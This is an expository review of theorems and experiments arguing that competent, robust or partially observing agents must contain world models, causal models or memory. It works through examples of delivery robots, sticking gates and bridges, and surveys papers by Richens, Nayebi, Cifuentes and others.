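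The one-step agent in the calculation by Harwood, Faustino and Altair reveals only which action is best in each state, not how well any of them works. The betting goals avoid this problem because both sides of a bet depend on the same unknown number. A bet on one push shows whether that number is above or below one half, and bets on more pushes narrow down its value.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

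Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount, each given different experience. The agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its own exploration and chose whatever was best according to those estimates. The recovery procedure could use only the agents' choices.

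The experiment used a simpler bet than the proof did, between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the gate example, the robot must choose between getting through r times in a row, which has probability pʳ, and failing s times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ. The observer varies the length of one run until the robot changes its choice, then solves for p.

For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 when the observer used goals of depth up to 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Greater depth lets the observer read the agent's estimates more precisely, but it can't correct wrong estimates. A version of the theorem in the paper covers this case. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether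 or not it is right.

Every agent failed some of the goals completely, with a normalised regret of 1, so the original theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovery was still accurate, and the average error shrank with depth at about the theorem's worst-case rate. Small mistakes in an agent's model can cause such failures when the bets are about long runs. Suppose a gate opens exactly half the time, but the robot believes it opens 52% of the time. If the robot can bet on either 100 openings in a row or 90 failures to open in a row, it will choose the openings. They are really 1,024 times less likely, so its normalised regret is 99.9%.

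This experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire a model, because the designers built one into every agent.

### Average regret and random choices

Nayebi explains how a model can be recovered from an agent that fails some goals badly. His theorem limits only the average regret, and it allows the agent to choose at random.

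He starts with a single bet. Let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Whenever it does, it gives up the difference between the two sides' chances of success, so its normalised regret is w times that difference, divided by the chance of the better side. In a bet on the gate the two chances add up to 1, so they are ½ + m and ½ − m for some margin m. The difference is 2m, and the regret is therefore

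δ = w · 2m / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

In the ten-push bet with k = 6, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so m is 0.15. If the robot picks the wrong side 10% of the time, its regret is 0.046, so an observer who knows that its regret on this bet is at most 0.046 can conclude that it picks the wrong side at most 10% of the time. Low regret is much weaker evidence that the robot picks the right side when the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, because a robot that always picked the wrong side would still have a regret of only 0.04.

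To estimate p, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of betting "more than k" over all thresholds from 0 to n, subtracts one half and divides by n. A perfect robot with ten pushes bets "more than" at the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, which gives (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, the same as before. If the average regret over all transitions and thresholds is at most δ̄, the average error of these estimates is at most

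t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is a margin between 0 and ½ that separates near-even bets from the rest. The first term shrinks as the number of pushes grows, but the regret term δ̄/c doesn't, and since c is always less than 1, it never falls below the average regret itself.

For example, a robot that picks the wrong side of every bet 10% of the time bets "more than" with probability 0.9 at the 70 thresholds from 0 to 69 and with probability 0.1 at the other 31. These probabilities sum to 66.1, which gives an estimate of 0.656. As the number of pushes grows, the estimate approaches 0.66 rather than 0.7. An observer could correct this robot's estimate by counting only the side it favours at each threshold, which would give 0.695 again. But a robot can also stay within a limit on average regret if it knows most of the town perfectly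 and is always wrong about a few gates. An observer can't recover the truth about those gates from the robot's choices, however many pushes the bets involve.

With a worst-case limit, randomising doesn't prevent accurate recovery. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for an agent that randomises its choices, provided its failure rate is below one half. At one half the method fails, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet wins half the time and never has a normalised regret above one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker than for a deterministic agent. For the gate with 100 pushes and δ = 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.081 instead of 0.051.

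### How few goals are enough?

Richens and colleagues state their theorem for an agent that is competent at every composite goal up to a given depth, which is a very large set of goals. Their proof uses only about n goals for each transition, but those goals are themselves enormous. The bet on ten pushes has to list all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures, of which 848 have at most six successes and 176 have more. With 100 pushes, there are more than 10³⁰ possible orders.

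Cifuentes shows that goals with only two lists are enough. He uses bets between a run of successes and a run of failures, like those in the experiment, and proves how accurate they are. A robot that knows the gate's true probability bets on 33 successes in a row rather than ten failures in a row, but switches to the ten failures when the alternative is 34 successes. From this switch, the observer can conclude that p is between 0.697 and 0.701.

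For an imperfect agent with a failure rate below one half, this method's error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the threshold bets. The chance of a run falls by a constant factor with each extra push, so a given failure rate can move the change by only a fixed number of pushes, however long the runs are. For this gate and δ = 0.2, the change moves by less than one push.

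However, the two alternatives in the example have chances of about 6 and 8 in a million, so a robot that makes the right choice will still almost always fail. Its normalised regret is zero because no robot could do better, but a training process that uses only successes and failures would need something like a million trials before it could favour this robot over one that chose wrongly. The threshold bets need far longer goals, but the better side always has at least an even chance, so mistakes show up much sooner. A smaller family of goals therefore does not necessarily make it easier for selection to find the agents that know the probabilities.

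An agent may also be competent with only some of its actions. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the theorem for such an agent. They define an affordance as an action that does what the agent intends in its current situation. A robot arm next to a block can pick it up, but the same movement from across the room grasps nothing. An agent that is good at deep goals using its affordances must have a partial world model, which covers those actions in those states and may cover nothing else.

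Their theorem lets the agent exceed its regret limit on a small fraction of tasks. If the goal depth is 100, the regret limit is 0.2 and the agent exceeds it on 1% of tasks, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being off by more than about 0.08. But this calculation assumes the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. A robot with a mistaken belief about one gate will lose many of the bets about that gate, so its failures may not be independent where its model is wrong.

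Khetarpal and colleagues also tested how useful partial models are for planning. They had a language model predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table and used the predictions to search for a good plan. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no reward in the four simulations it was allowed, while a search over only the afforded actions found one after 2.75 simulations on average. The language model's instructions described the robot's basic skills, so this is evidence that partial models reduce the computation needed for planning, but not that competent agents acquire them.

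### Do ordinary tasks contain these bets?

In all these proofs, the observer sets the bets, and each bet is close to a question about the probability itself. The setup resembles a game in which one player finds the other's secret number by asking whether it is higher or lower than 50, then 75, and so on. Someone who answers correctly every time must have information about the number. Competence at the bets therefore implies knowledge of the probability almost directly, and the argument depends mostly on the assumption that a capable agent would be competent at them.

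Richens and colleagues get this assumption from their definition of generality, since an agent that can achieve every composite goal up to some depth can also win the bets. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This holds for agents that are general in their sense, but an agent could excel at ten thousand other tasks without ever facing such a bet. Nayebi's theorem has the same limitation because it averages regret over betting goals, so low average regret on parcel deliveries wouldn't satisfy its condition.

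The bets also test little of the robot's ability to navigate. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent can move at random after its first action. Random movement eventually brings the robot back to the gate for its next push, and the goals carry no penalty for delay. A robot could therefore win every bet and still be useless for delivering parcels. Cifuentes also uses random movement to extend the theorem to agents that can't see where they are, but he adds that this extension might not hold if the goals penalized delay.

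Ordinary tasks can also reveal a probability in this way, without anyone inventing a betting goal. The robot in the earlier example should try a bridge only if the probability that it is open is greater than 12/L, where L is the length of the detour in minutes. Detours of 16, 18 and 20 minutes set thresholds of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.6. If the robot tries the bridge when the detour takes 18 minutes but not when it takes 16, and its choices are optimal, then the probability is between 0.67 and 0.75. The thresholds come from the addresses on the robot's round, and a wrong choice delays its deliveries.

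This works only if the agent has to weigh the same risk against many alternatives whose values the observer knows. If every detour takes equally long, there is only one threshold. If the alternative is another unreliable bridge, the robot's choice shows only which bridge is better to try. The maintenance robot's choice of the engineer over the repair likewise reveals only a comparison between two unknown chances of success. The accuracy of the model required for ordinary success therefore depends on how finely the agent's tasks divide the range of probabilities and how much a wrong choice hurts its performance. When actions always have the same effect, there are no intermediate probabilities to estimate, so ordinary trips were enough to reveal the street map of a town with reliable streets.

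Experimenters can at least test some artificial agents on the bets directly. Richens and colleagues note that several recent systems follow instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language the researchers use to state goals, including instructions the systems never saw in training. If such a system did well on the bets, the theorem would apply to it, whatever tasks it usually performs. The recovered model would still contain only transition probabilities, which leave out some of the causal knowledge an agent may need when its environment changes. Recovering the model also wouldn't show that the system uses it to plan.

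Nobody can give such instructions to an animal, so the bets would have to come from nature, and Richens and colleagues suggest that they do. An animal that has to choose correctly the first time, because a mistake could kill it, faces either-or tasks like those in the proof. This might explain how world models evolved without any special pressure from social life or uncertain food. This is plausible for choices like the one about the bridge, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which isn't true if the agent can die. The effect of each choice on natural selection also depends on how often the choice comes up and how many offspring depend on it. An animal that has to choose between two water holes every dry season needs to know which is more likely to have water, but it may never face a choice that depends on how likely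 each one is to have water.

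## What more must an agent know to succeed when the environment changes?

The betting goals vary what the agent is trying to do, but the environment always works the same way. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and change the environment. They proved that an agent that still decides well across a large enough range of changes must have learned what causes what.

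Transportability theory had already established what causal knowledge an agent needs in a new setting if it can rely only on causal assumptions. Neural networks also exploit many regularities that aren't causal, so it remained possible that they could adapt without learning causes.

### Seeing a closed bridge and closing one

Suppose that on 40% of days a town's bridge is closed and its market square is jammed, and on another 40% the bridge is open and the square is clear. On 10% the bridge is closed but the square is clear, and on the remaining 10% the bridge is open but the square is jammed. Closing the bridge may send traffic into the square, or the police may close the bridge when the square jams, to stop more cars arriving.

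A causal graph represents each story with an arrow from cause to effect. The arrow goes from bridge to square in the first town and from square to bridge in the second. The graph becomes a causal model when we add the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If engineers close the bridge for repairs, the chance of a jam is 0.8 in the first town but stays at 0.5 in the second, because the repairs are unrelated to traffic. A robot that sees the bridge closed on an ordinary morning should put the chance at 0.8 in both towns. The probability of a jam given that the bridge is seen to be closed is usually written P(jam | closed), and the probability when someone intervenes to close it is written P(jam | do(closed)).

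The difference matters to a delivery robot choosing between a route through the square and the ring road. The square route takes 12 minutes when clear and 32 when jammed, while the ring road always takes 20, so the square is faster on average if the chance of a jam is below 0.4. If engineers keep the bridge open all day, that chance is 0.2 in the first town and 0.5 in the second, so the robot should use the square in the first and the ring road in the second.

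The robot can't tell from ordinary experience which town it is in, because both towns produce the same records. Choosing the ring road adds 4 minutes on average in the first town, and choosing the square adds 2 in the second. To keep its worst-case average delay as small as possible, the robot should choose the square two-thirds of the time, which adds an average of 1⅓ minutes in either town. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to a changed environment can involve a hidden problem of causal discovery. If the training data and the agent's other assumptions don't determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee good decisions after the change. In this example, records from a few days when engineers held the bridge open would be enough to identify the town.

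### The assumptions and the theorems

The theorems concern a single decision and a utility function, which gives the score for each combination of decision and circumstances (for the robot, fewer minutes is better). The observer knows this function. There are four main conditions:

- The decision doesn't affect any of the circumstances that influence the score. One small robot doesn't cause traffic jams. Classification and prediction usually meet this condition, but most control problems don't.
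- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the circumstances. This excludes cases like the greenhouse with the insulated cover, where one action works in any weather.
- The variables include all common causes. The agent need not observe them.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know here it must also know when nobody tells it. (An agent that has to detect the change also needs memory.)

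The interventions are "local": they fix a variable or change its value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as swapping open and closed. A rule that made the bridge depend on the square would create a causal loop in the first town, so an observer would need to know the graph before using such a rule. Local interventions avoid this problem. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs with stated probabilities.

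Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent is optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, its policy determines the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of travel times but not their average, and so never affects the best decision.

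### How the robot's choices reveal the arrow

Let a be the unknown chance of a jam when engineers close the bridge. An observer can find it from the robot's choices alone:

1. The engineers close the bridge, and the robot takes the ring road. This shows only that a is at least 0.4.
2. The observer looks for a situation in which the other choice is certainly better. If the police also keep the square clear, the utility function is enough to show that the square is faster.
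3. The observer mixes the two situations. The engineers always close the bridge, and the police clear the square with probability 1 − q. The robot knows q but not whether the police have come. The chance of a jam is now qa, so the route through the square takes 12 + 20qa minutes on average.
4. As the observer raises q from zero, the robot switches to the ring road when qa reaches 0.4. So a is 0.4 divided by the value of q at the switch.

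The observer then repeats the test with the bridge held open. In the first town the robot now prefers the square, so the observer has to mix in a guaranteed jam instead of a clear square. The chance of a jam is then qb + (1 − q), where b is the chance of a jam in the square with the bridge open, and the robot again switches when the combined chance is 0.4.

| | Closures cause jams | Jams cause closures |
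|---|---|---|
| Bridge held closed: switch at | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
| Chance of a jam | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bridge held open: switch at | q = 0.75 | q = 0.8 |
| Chance of a jam | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The bridge changes the chance of a jam in the first town but not in the second, so only the first has an arrow from bridge to square. To test for the opposite arrow, the observer would fix the state of the square and measure how often the bridge is closed, but this requires a robot whose score also depends on the bridge. A robot that never crosses the river doesn't need to know how often jams close the bridge, and the observer can't use the theorem to recover it.

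For larger graphs, the proof works backwards from the score. Suppose a high river sometimes closes the bridge in the first town but has no direct effect on the square. If it closes the bridge with probability r, the chance of a jam is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r). When the robot's switch shows that this chance is 0.68, r must be 0.8. The observer has learned how the river affects the bridge from a robot whose score depends only on the square. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition that, to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must know what influences it, what influences those influences, and so on.

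### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents whose regret stays below a limit after every intervention. (Regret here is the plain shortfall in the score, not a fraction of the best.)

If the robot is allowed to lose up to one minute on average, it can take either route when the chance of a jam is between 0.35 and 0.45. In the first town, the observer could then estimate a as anywhere from 0.71 to 0.91 and b as anywhere from 0.13 to 0.26. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still detect the arrow. If closing the bridge only raised the chance of a jam from 0.48 to 0.52, the ranges would overlap and the observer could miss the arrow. In general, when the regret limit is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. The observer may miss weak arrows but never adds a false one.

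Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They used the true model to compute the best decision in each case, and had the simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit. When the limit was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions before any intervention, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated agents were robust because their decisions were computed from the true model, so the experiment doesn't show whether training produces such agents.

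The procedure could still be useful where people can change something but not measure it. Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that doctors can cure but can't observe directly. Someone could cure one of them across a population, watch how a doctor adapts prescriptions for pain relief, and work out whether that disease causes the other.

### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues' theorem about goals recovers transition probabilities, which can leave the direction of a causal arrow undetermined. Suppose the bridge and the square are two parts of the town's state, and each morning's state is a fresh draw from the four original percentages, whatever the robot did the day before. Those percentages are then the only transition probabilities. They are enough for the robot to pursue any goal in the unaltered town, but they fit both graphs. Nayebi notes that a transition function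 need not determine the causal relations between parts of the state at the same moment. The robot needs to have the direction right only to succeed in a changed town, where someone holds the bridge open or closed.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with the causal model can work out the best decision for any other utility function over the same variables, without new data. In their setting, then, an agent that can adapt to every change while pursuing one goal must know enough to pursue other goals that depend on those variables. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, treat generality across environments and generality across goals as separate axes, and require an agent to handle both.

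### What would have happened otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels:

- Association: how likely is a jam, given that the bridge is closed?
- Intervention: how likely is a jam if engineers close the bridge?
- Counterfactual: the bridge was closed today and the square jammed, so would it have jammed if the bridge had been open?

Data from the first level are almost never enough to answer every question at the second. Richens and Everitt's theorem derives second-level information from an agent's decisions, and Nayebi shows that the betting goals can also provide it. His Corollary 1 bounds the average error in the estimated probabilities of each next state if the agent is made to take a given action. The bound is the same as before, plus an allowance for any difference between what follows when the agent chooses an action and what would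 follow if someone imposed it. Such a difference could arise if the robot pushed a sticking gate only on dry days, when the wood was less swollen, and the recorded state didn't include the weather.

Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities isn't enough, in general, to answer counterfactual questions (Corollary 2). Consider a gate with an electronic lock. The robot can push the gate or ring a bell, and the lock tosses a hidden coin at each attempt. One type of lock opens only on heads, whichever the robot does. Another type opens to a push only on heads and to a ring only on tails. Pushing and ringing each work half the time with either lock.

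If the robot pushes and the gate stays shut, ringing would certainly have failed with the first lock and certainly have worked with the second. No series of attempts can tell the locks apart, because the robot makes only one choice per toss. A robot that is wrong about the lock loses no deliveries, so selection for deliveries can't remove it. The exception is an environment where each action has a single fixed result in each state, because anyone who knows what every action does there also knows what the other action would have done.

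### When the agent's decisions change the environment

A robot that blocks a lane while unloading may cause the jam it is trying to avoid. Richens and Everitt exclude such effects from their theorems, though they expected the results to extend to these cases. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an algorithm for them, which also works backwards from the score and uses the same switches.

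In one example, the agent's decision affects a variable X, and the question is whether X affects another variable, Y. With X held at 0, the agent switches at q = 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.7 that Y is 0. With X held at 1, the probability is 0.1, so X must be a cause of Y. (The paper defines the score as "D AND Y", but these numbers fit an agent that scores when its decision D equals Y.)

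This algorithm requires an exactly optimal agent, and it doesn't recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects. For example, it wouldn't recover the chance that the robot's own unloading blocks the lane. Another paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), applies the approach to agents that make a series of decisions without seeing the full state of their environment.

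### How many changes must the agent handle?

The condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem is very demanding. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two). Ten such variables allow about a million combinations, and mixtures of these can produce any probability distribution over the variables. The proof doesn't use them all, but it can need up to 5,120 switches because it tests each variable with the other nine held in up to 512 arrangements.

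Probably no real agent meets this condition for everything that affects its success. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without experimenting on patients, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are related. But nobody expects the doctor to do equally well after every possible change to a patient's body. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. This is plausible, and the bridge example supports it, since two series of tests were enough to show one arrow.

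The mixtures matter as much as the number of variables. Suppose closing the bridge raises the chance of a jam from 0.5 to 0.8, and the robot only faces days when the bridge is certainly open or certainly closed. The ring road is best on all of them, so the robot can always choose the best route without knowing that the bridge affects the square. It needs to know the probabilities only if it must also choose a route on days when, for example, there is a 40% chance that the police will clear the square.

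## What must an agent remember when it cannot see everything?

The theorems about goals assume that the agent always sees the full state of its environment, and the theorems about changed environments assume that it knows what has changed. A delivery robot often lacks both kinds of information. At a junction near the river, its camera may show the same street whether the bridge around the bend is open or closed, so it can choose the right turn only by remembering something it heard an hour ago. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts to be equally capable. Later work has produced several answers, which differ mainly because they concern different tasks.

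### Histories and tests

An environment is partially observed if the agent's observations depend on the state but don't always determine it. The agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions up to and including the latest observation. The agent's internal state may keep only part of that history.

A test is a sequence of actions together with an event that may follow, such as "turn left, drive two streets, and the camera shows the far bank". Each test has a definite probability of success after a given history. The agent can check a test's result without seeing the hidden state, because tests involve only actions and observations. Nayebi uses the list of the tests' success probabilities in place of the transition probabilities. Under partial observation, having a world model therefore means having enough information to work out that list, at least approximately.

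He needs this change because the earlier recovery method fails when different hidden states look alike. That method inferred that a sticking gate opened 70% of the time from the robot's bets on the number of successful pushes. Suppose a town instead has two identical-looking gates, one that opens 90% of the time and one that opens 50% of the time, and the robot is equally likely to arrive at either before each push. Each push then works with probability 0.7, and the number of successes in ten pushes has the same distribution as with a single 70% gate. A perfect robot would make the same bets in either case, so its bets can't reveal whether the town has one gate or two.

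### One internal state after two histories

Aliasing means having the same internal state after two different histories. Suppose a robot hears on the morning radio either that the bridge is in service, in which case a crossing has an 80% chance of success, or that engineers are working on it, in which case the chance is 20%. Either way, the robot later reaches the same junction and sees the same street. It then has to bet yes or no on whether the test "drive to the bridge and cross" would succeed, and it wins if its answer is right.

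If the robot's internal state is the same after both reports, it must answer yes with the same probability, q, in both cases. The argument then takes three steps:

1. After the good report the wrong answer is no, which the robot gives with probability 1 − q. After the bad report the wrong answer is yes, which it gives with probability q.
2. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever q is, so on average the robot gives the wrong answer half the time. Tossing a coin doesn't help.
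3. Both chances are 0.3 away from one half. By the lemma on wrong bets, a wrong answer at that margin has a normalised regret of 4(0.3)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75. (The robot wins 20% of the time when it could have won 80%.) Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least 0.375.

Nayebi's Theorem 5 extends this to many histories and tests. Suppose we draw a test and a pair of histories with the same last observation. Let A be the share of draws in which the test calls for opposite bets after the two histories, with margins of at least γ, but the agent merges them, meaning that it has the same internal state after both. Then the agent's average regret is at least A·c/2, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With a margin of 0.3, c is 0.75, so a robot that merges such histories on 20% of draws has an average regret of at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. A robot with an average regret of 0.03 can merge them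 on at most 8% of draws.

The two histories must end with the same observation so that the robot can't get the answer by looking. The theorem wouldn't apply to a robot that chalks a mark on the road after the good report, because it would later see the mark. That robot would still be storing the report, but on the road rather than in its internal memory.

Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem also implies that a regulator must remember what it heard about a bridge, but it assumes exact optimality. Theorem 5 shows how much an imperfect agent can forget, but it only requires the agent to distinguish histories in which opposite bets are clearly right. A robot can merge a 90% chance of crossing with a 60% chance, since yes is the right answer to both. The theorem also sets only a minimum for what the agent's memory must distinguish. A robot that records every broadcast meets that minimum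 because it never merges two different reports, even if it can't work out from the recording whether to cross.

### What the agent's bets reveal

Theorem 2 bounds the agent's probability of answering wrongly. Suppose the robot's average regret is 0.03, and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.3. On those bets, its average probability of answering wrongly is at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75) = 8%. Nayebi concludes that low regret selects for an internal mechanism that can predict the results of many tests. This is informative only if the right answers vary. If every question concerns a bridge that is nearly always open, a robot can do well by always answering yes, like the greenhouse regulator that always closes the cover. Nayebi therefore requires a reasonable share of both confident yeses and confident noes.

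Even a robot that never bets wrongly may reveal very little about the probabilities. Suppose a drawbridge the robot hasn't seen yet is down all day with probability r > 1/2, and otherwise up all day. Nothing the robot does changes this, so every test has a probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1, and the best bet is yes exactly when the test would succeed with the bridge down. The best bets are therefore the same for r = 0.6 as for r = 0.9. Nayebi uses an environment like this to prove that bets at even odds can't, in general, reveal more than which side of one half a probability is on.

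With the sticking gate, an observer could get around this problem by asking about many pushes, because each push was a fresh trial. Here every look gives the same result as the first, so looking again provides no new information.

Theorem 3 solves the problem by changing the alternative. The robot can now bet on the test or take a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. A perfect robot bets on the test whenever its probability is higher than λ. If the observer offers ten tickets in turn, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the robot turns down six of them when r is 0.6 and nine when r is 0.9. The fraction it turns down is the observer's estimate. (If the robot randomises, the observer uses its average probability of turning a ticket down.)

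To see how mistakes affect the estimate, suppose the robot overestimates a probability by Δ and so turns down some tickets it should have taken. Its loss on these tickets rises steadily from zero to Δ, which averages out to Δ²/2 over all possible tickets. Its average normalised regret is at least this large, so Δ² can't be more than twice the regret. For K evenly spaced tickets, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most

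2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten tickets, a perfect robot's probabilities can be off by at most 0.05. If the average regret is 0.01, the root-mean-square error can be as high as 0.15, and adding more tickets only lowers this limit to 0.14.

These bets also require a more detailed memory. A robot should take a 75% ticket over a 60% chance but not over a 90% chance, and it can't do both if its internal state is the same in the two cases. Detours of different lengths had the same effect in Wentworth's example.

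Theorem 3 recovers one prediction at a time and doesn't show how predictions change as the agent sees more. Theorem 4 also recovers the updating rule, but only in environments where a finite set of core tests determines the other predictions linearly. With four core tests, five actions and ten possible observations, the observer must estimate 204 probabilities after each of four suitably different histories, using a set of tickets for each one. Nayebi thinks the linear assumption can hold in restricted deployments that somebody can reset. For open-ended deployments, he suggests Theorem 3, which makes no assumption about how the environment develops.

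### Hidden regimes and the comparison with emotion

Corollary 4 applies the no-aliasing argument to a hidden regime, a condition that changes the right answer to the same question. Suppose a trip through the market square takes under 15 minutes 80% of the time on ordinary days but only 20% on festival days. The robot sees decorated stalls in the morning, but by noon it is at a junction that looks the same on both kinds of day. If its average regret is 0.015 on pairs of histories like these, one from each kind of day, it can fail to distinguish the regimes on at most 2 × 0.015/0.75 = 4% of draws. To do this at noon using what it saw in the morning, the robot must have kept track of the regime in between.

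Nayebi compares internal variables of this kind to emotions. Researchers who study emotion in the brain describe states that influence an animal's actions, attention and learning across many tasks. Nayebi suggests that an agent which performs well under a mixture of regimes similarly needs persistent variables. He limits the comparison to functional organisation and doesn't commit to any theory of emotion or to a claim about what the agent feels.

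In an Alignment Forum post, Nayebi writes that in biological brains we call such variables affect or primitive emotions, like fear and curiosity, and that capable agents may well be conscious. He also says that the step from his theorems to subjective experience is unproven, and that it is unclear whether the "functional emotions" researchers have identified in language models work like human emotions.

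The corollary is weaker than even the modest version of this comparison. A single stored bit meaning "festival today" satisfies it, and the proof does not require that bit to affect attention, learning or any task except the one where the regime matters. The proof also allows the agent to store the information in several separate places instead of in one variable that influences everything.

### Remembering which environment this is

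Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about memory from how an agent acts to achieve its goals, without asking it to bet. Their agent faces several domains, which are versions of the environment with different transition probabilities. It has to find out which domain it is in from its own experience.

Two domains can differ without requiring any memory, because the same action may work in both. The separation theorem therefore assumes a shared bottleneck, a state that any policy close enough to optimal in either domain reaches with at least a certain probability. The two domains must have no good actions in common at this state, and in each domain every good action must be better than every action that isn't good by at least a fixed amount, called the value gap.

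Suppose the bridge is open in one domain and closed in the other, and every good route passes through the junction before the bridge. The value gap at the junction is 0.5, but a wrong turn there lowers the robot's total score by 0.45 because later rewards count for less. If the robot's total score is within 0.045 of the best possible in each domain, it can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time. So it takes the bridge road at least 90% of the time when the bridge is open and at most 10% of the time when it is closed.

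For a given goal, the robot's choice depends only on its internal state, so the probabilities of its internal states must differ between the two domains by at least 0.8 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of states. If the two domains are equally common, someone who could read the robot's memory could identify the domain correctly at least 90% of the time. In general, the total variation distance is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. Each η is the robot's shortfall in one domain divided by the product of the probability of reaching the bottleneck, the discount at that point and the value gap.

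An agent can know which way to turn without knowing the transition probabilities. To show that these probabilities can be decoded from memory, Yamin and colleagues add a condition called value-sufficiency, which requires the agent's memory to contain enough information to estimate the value of every action for a set of extra goals. These goals are designed so that each value is an average over the possible next states. If the estimates are within ε of the true values, two situations with the same memory can differ by at most 2ε in any of these averages. A decoder can then assign to each memory state the transition probabilities of any one situation that produces it.

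Most of the result comes from this condition. It requires the memory to contain the averages for every action, including actions a good agent would never take, and those averages are themselves facts about the transition probabilities. Near-optimal behaviour on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that the memory contains them all.

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and the agent knows which. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent can only find out which domain it is in by moving up or down at the fork and seeing where it goes. An agent that has no memory and always takes the same action in the same cell can succeed in at most half of the episodes.

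The researchers trained six kinds of agent, eight times each. They tried to read the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork, and to predict its next cell from its internal state and action. The baseline in the last column is the error from always guessing the most common next cell.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of reading the domain on later visits | Next-cell error at the fork (baseline) |
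|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

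For the four agents that weren't told the domain, the accuracy of reading it on the first visit to the fork was 0.48, no better than chance. After an agent with a memory had tried an arm and come back, its memory almost always contained the domain. This is good evidence that training can produce the distinction between domains when the task needs it. The success rates are harder to interpret. The first agent's lack of memory explains why its success rate couldn't get above 0.5, but not why it fell to 0.19. Yamin and colleagues attribute the further drop to conflicting training signals, which left the agent dithering at the fork. Training problems probably held back the recurrent networks too, since the one that was told the domain still scored only 0.78.

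ForkWorld also doesn't quite meet the conditions of the separation theorem. The theorem compares each agent with the best policy for its domain, and in ForkWorld that policy goes straight to the goal and visits the fork only once. On a first visit, no agent's memory can depend on the domain, so the agent has to guess, and in at least one domain it will sometimes turn the wrong way. A wrong turn loses only about 0.04 of the score, but that is enough to put the agent outside the theorem's limit. The theorem applies more naturally when the evidence comes before the bottleneck, as when the robot hears about the bridge on the morning radio.

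### Recovering what the agent can't see

Cifuentes proves that an observer can recover the hidden transition probabilities even from an agent whose observations are uninformative. The error in the recovered probabilities has the same limit as for an agent that sees everything and randomises its choices, and the agent's failure rate must again be below one half.

This doesn't contradict the example of the two identical gates, because Cifuentes states his goals in terms of the true states. The robot might have to choose between getting through the north gate at most six times in ten pushes and getting through it more than six. It can't tell the north gate from the south one, but whoever scores the attempt can. The robot signals its choice, then moves and pushes at random until it has pushed the north gate ten times. It may never find out whether it succeeded. To choose well, it only needs to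 know how often the north gate opens.

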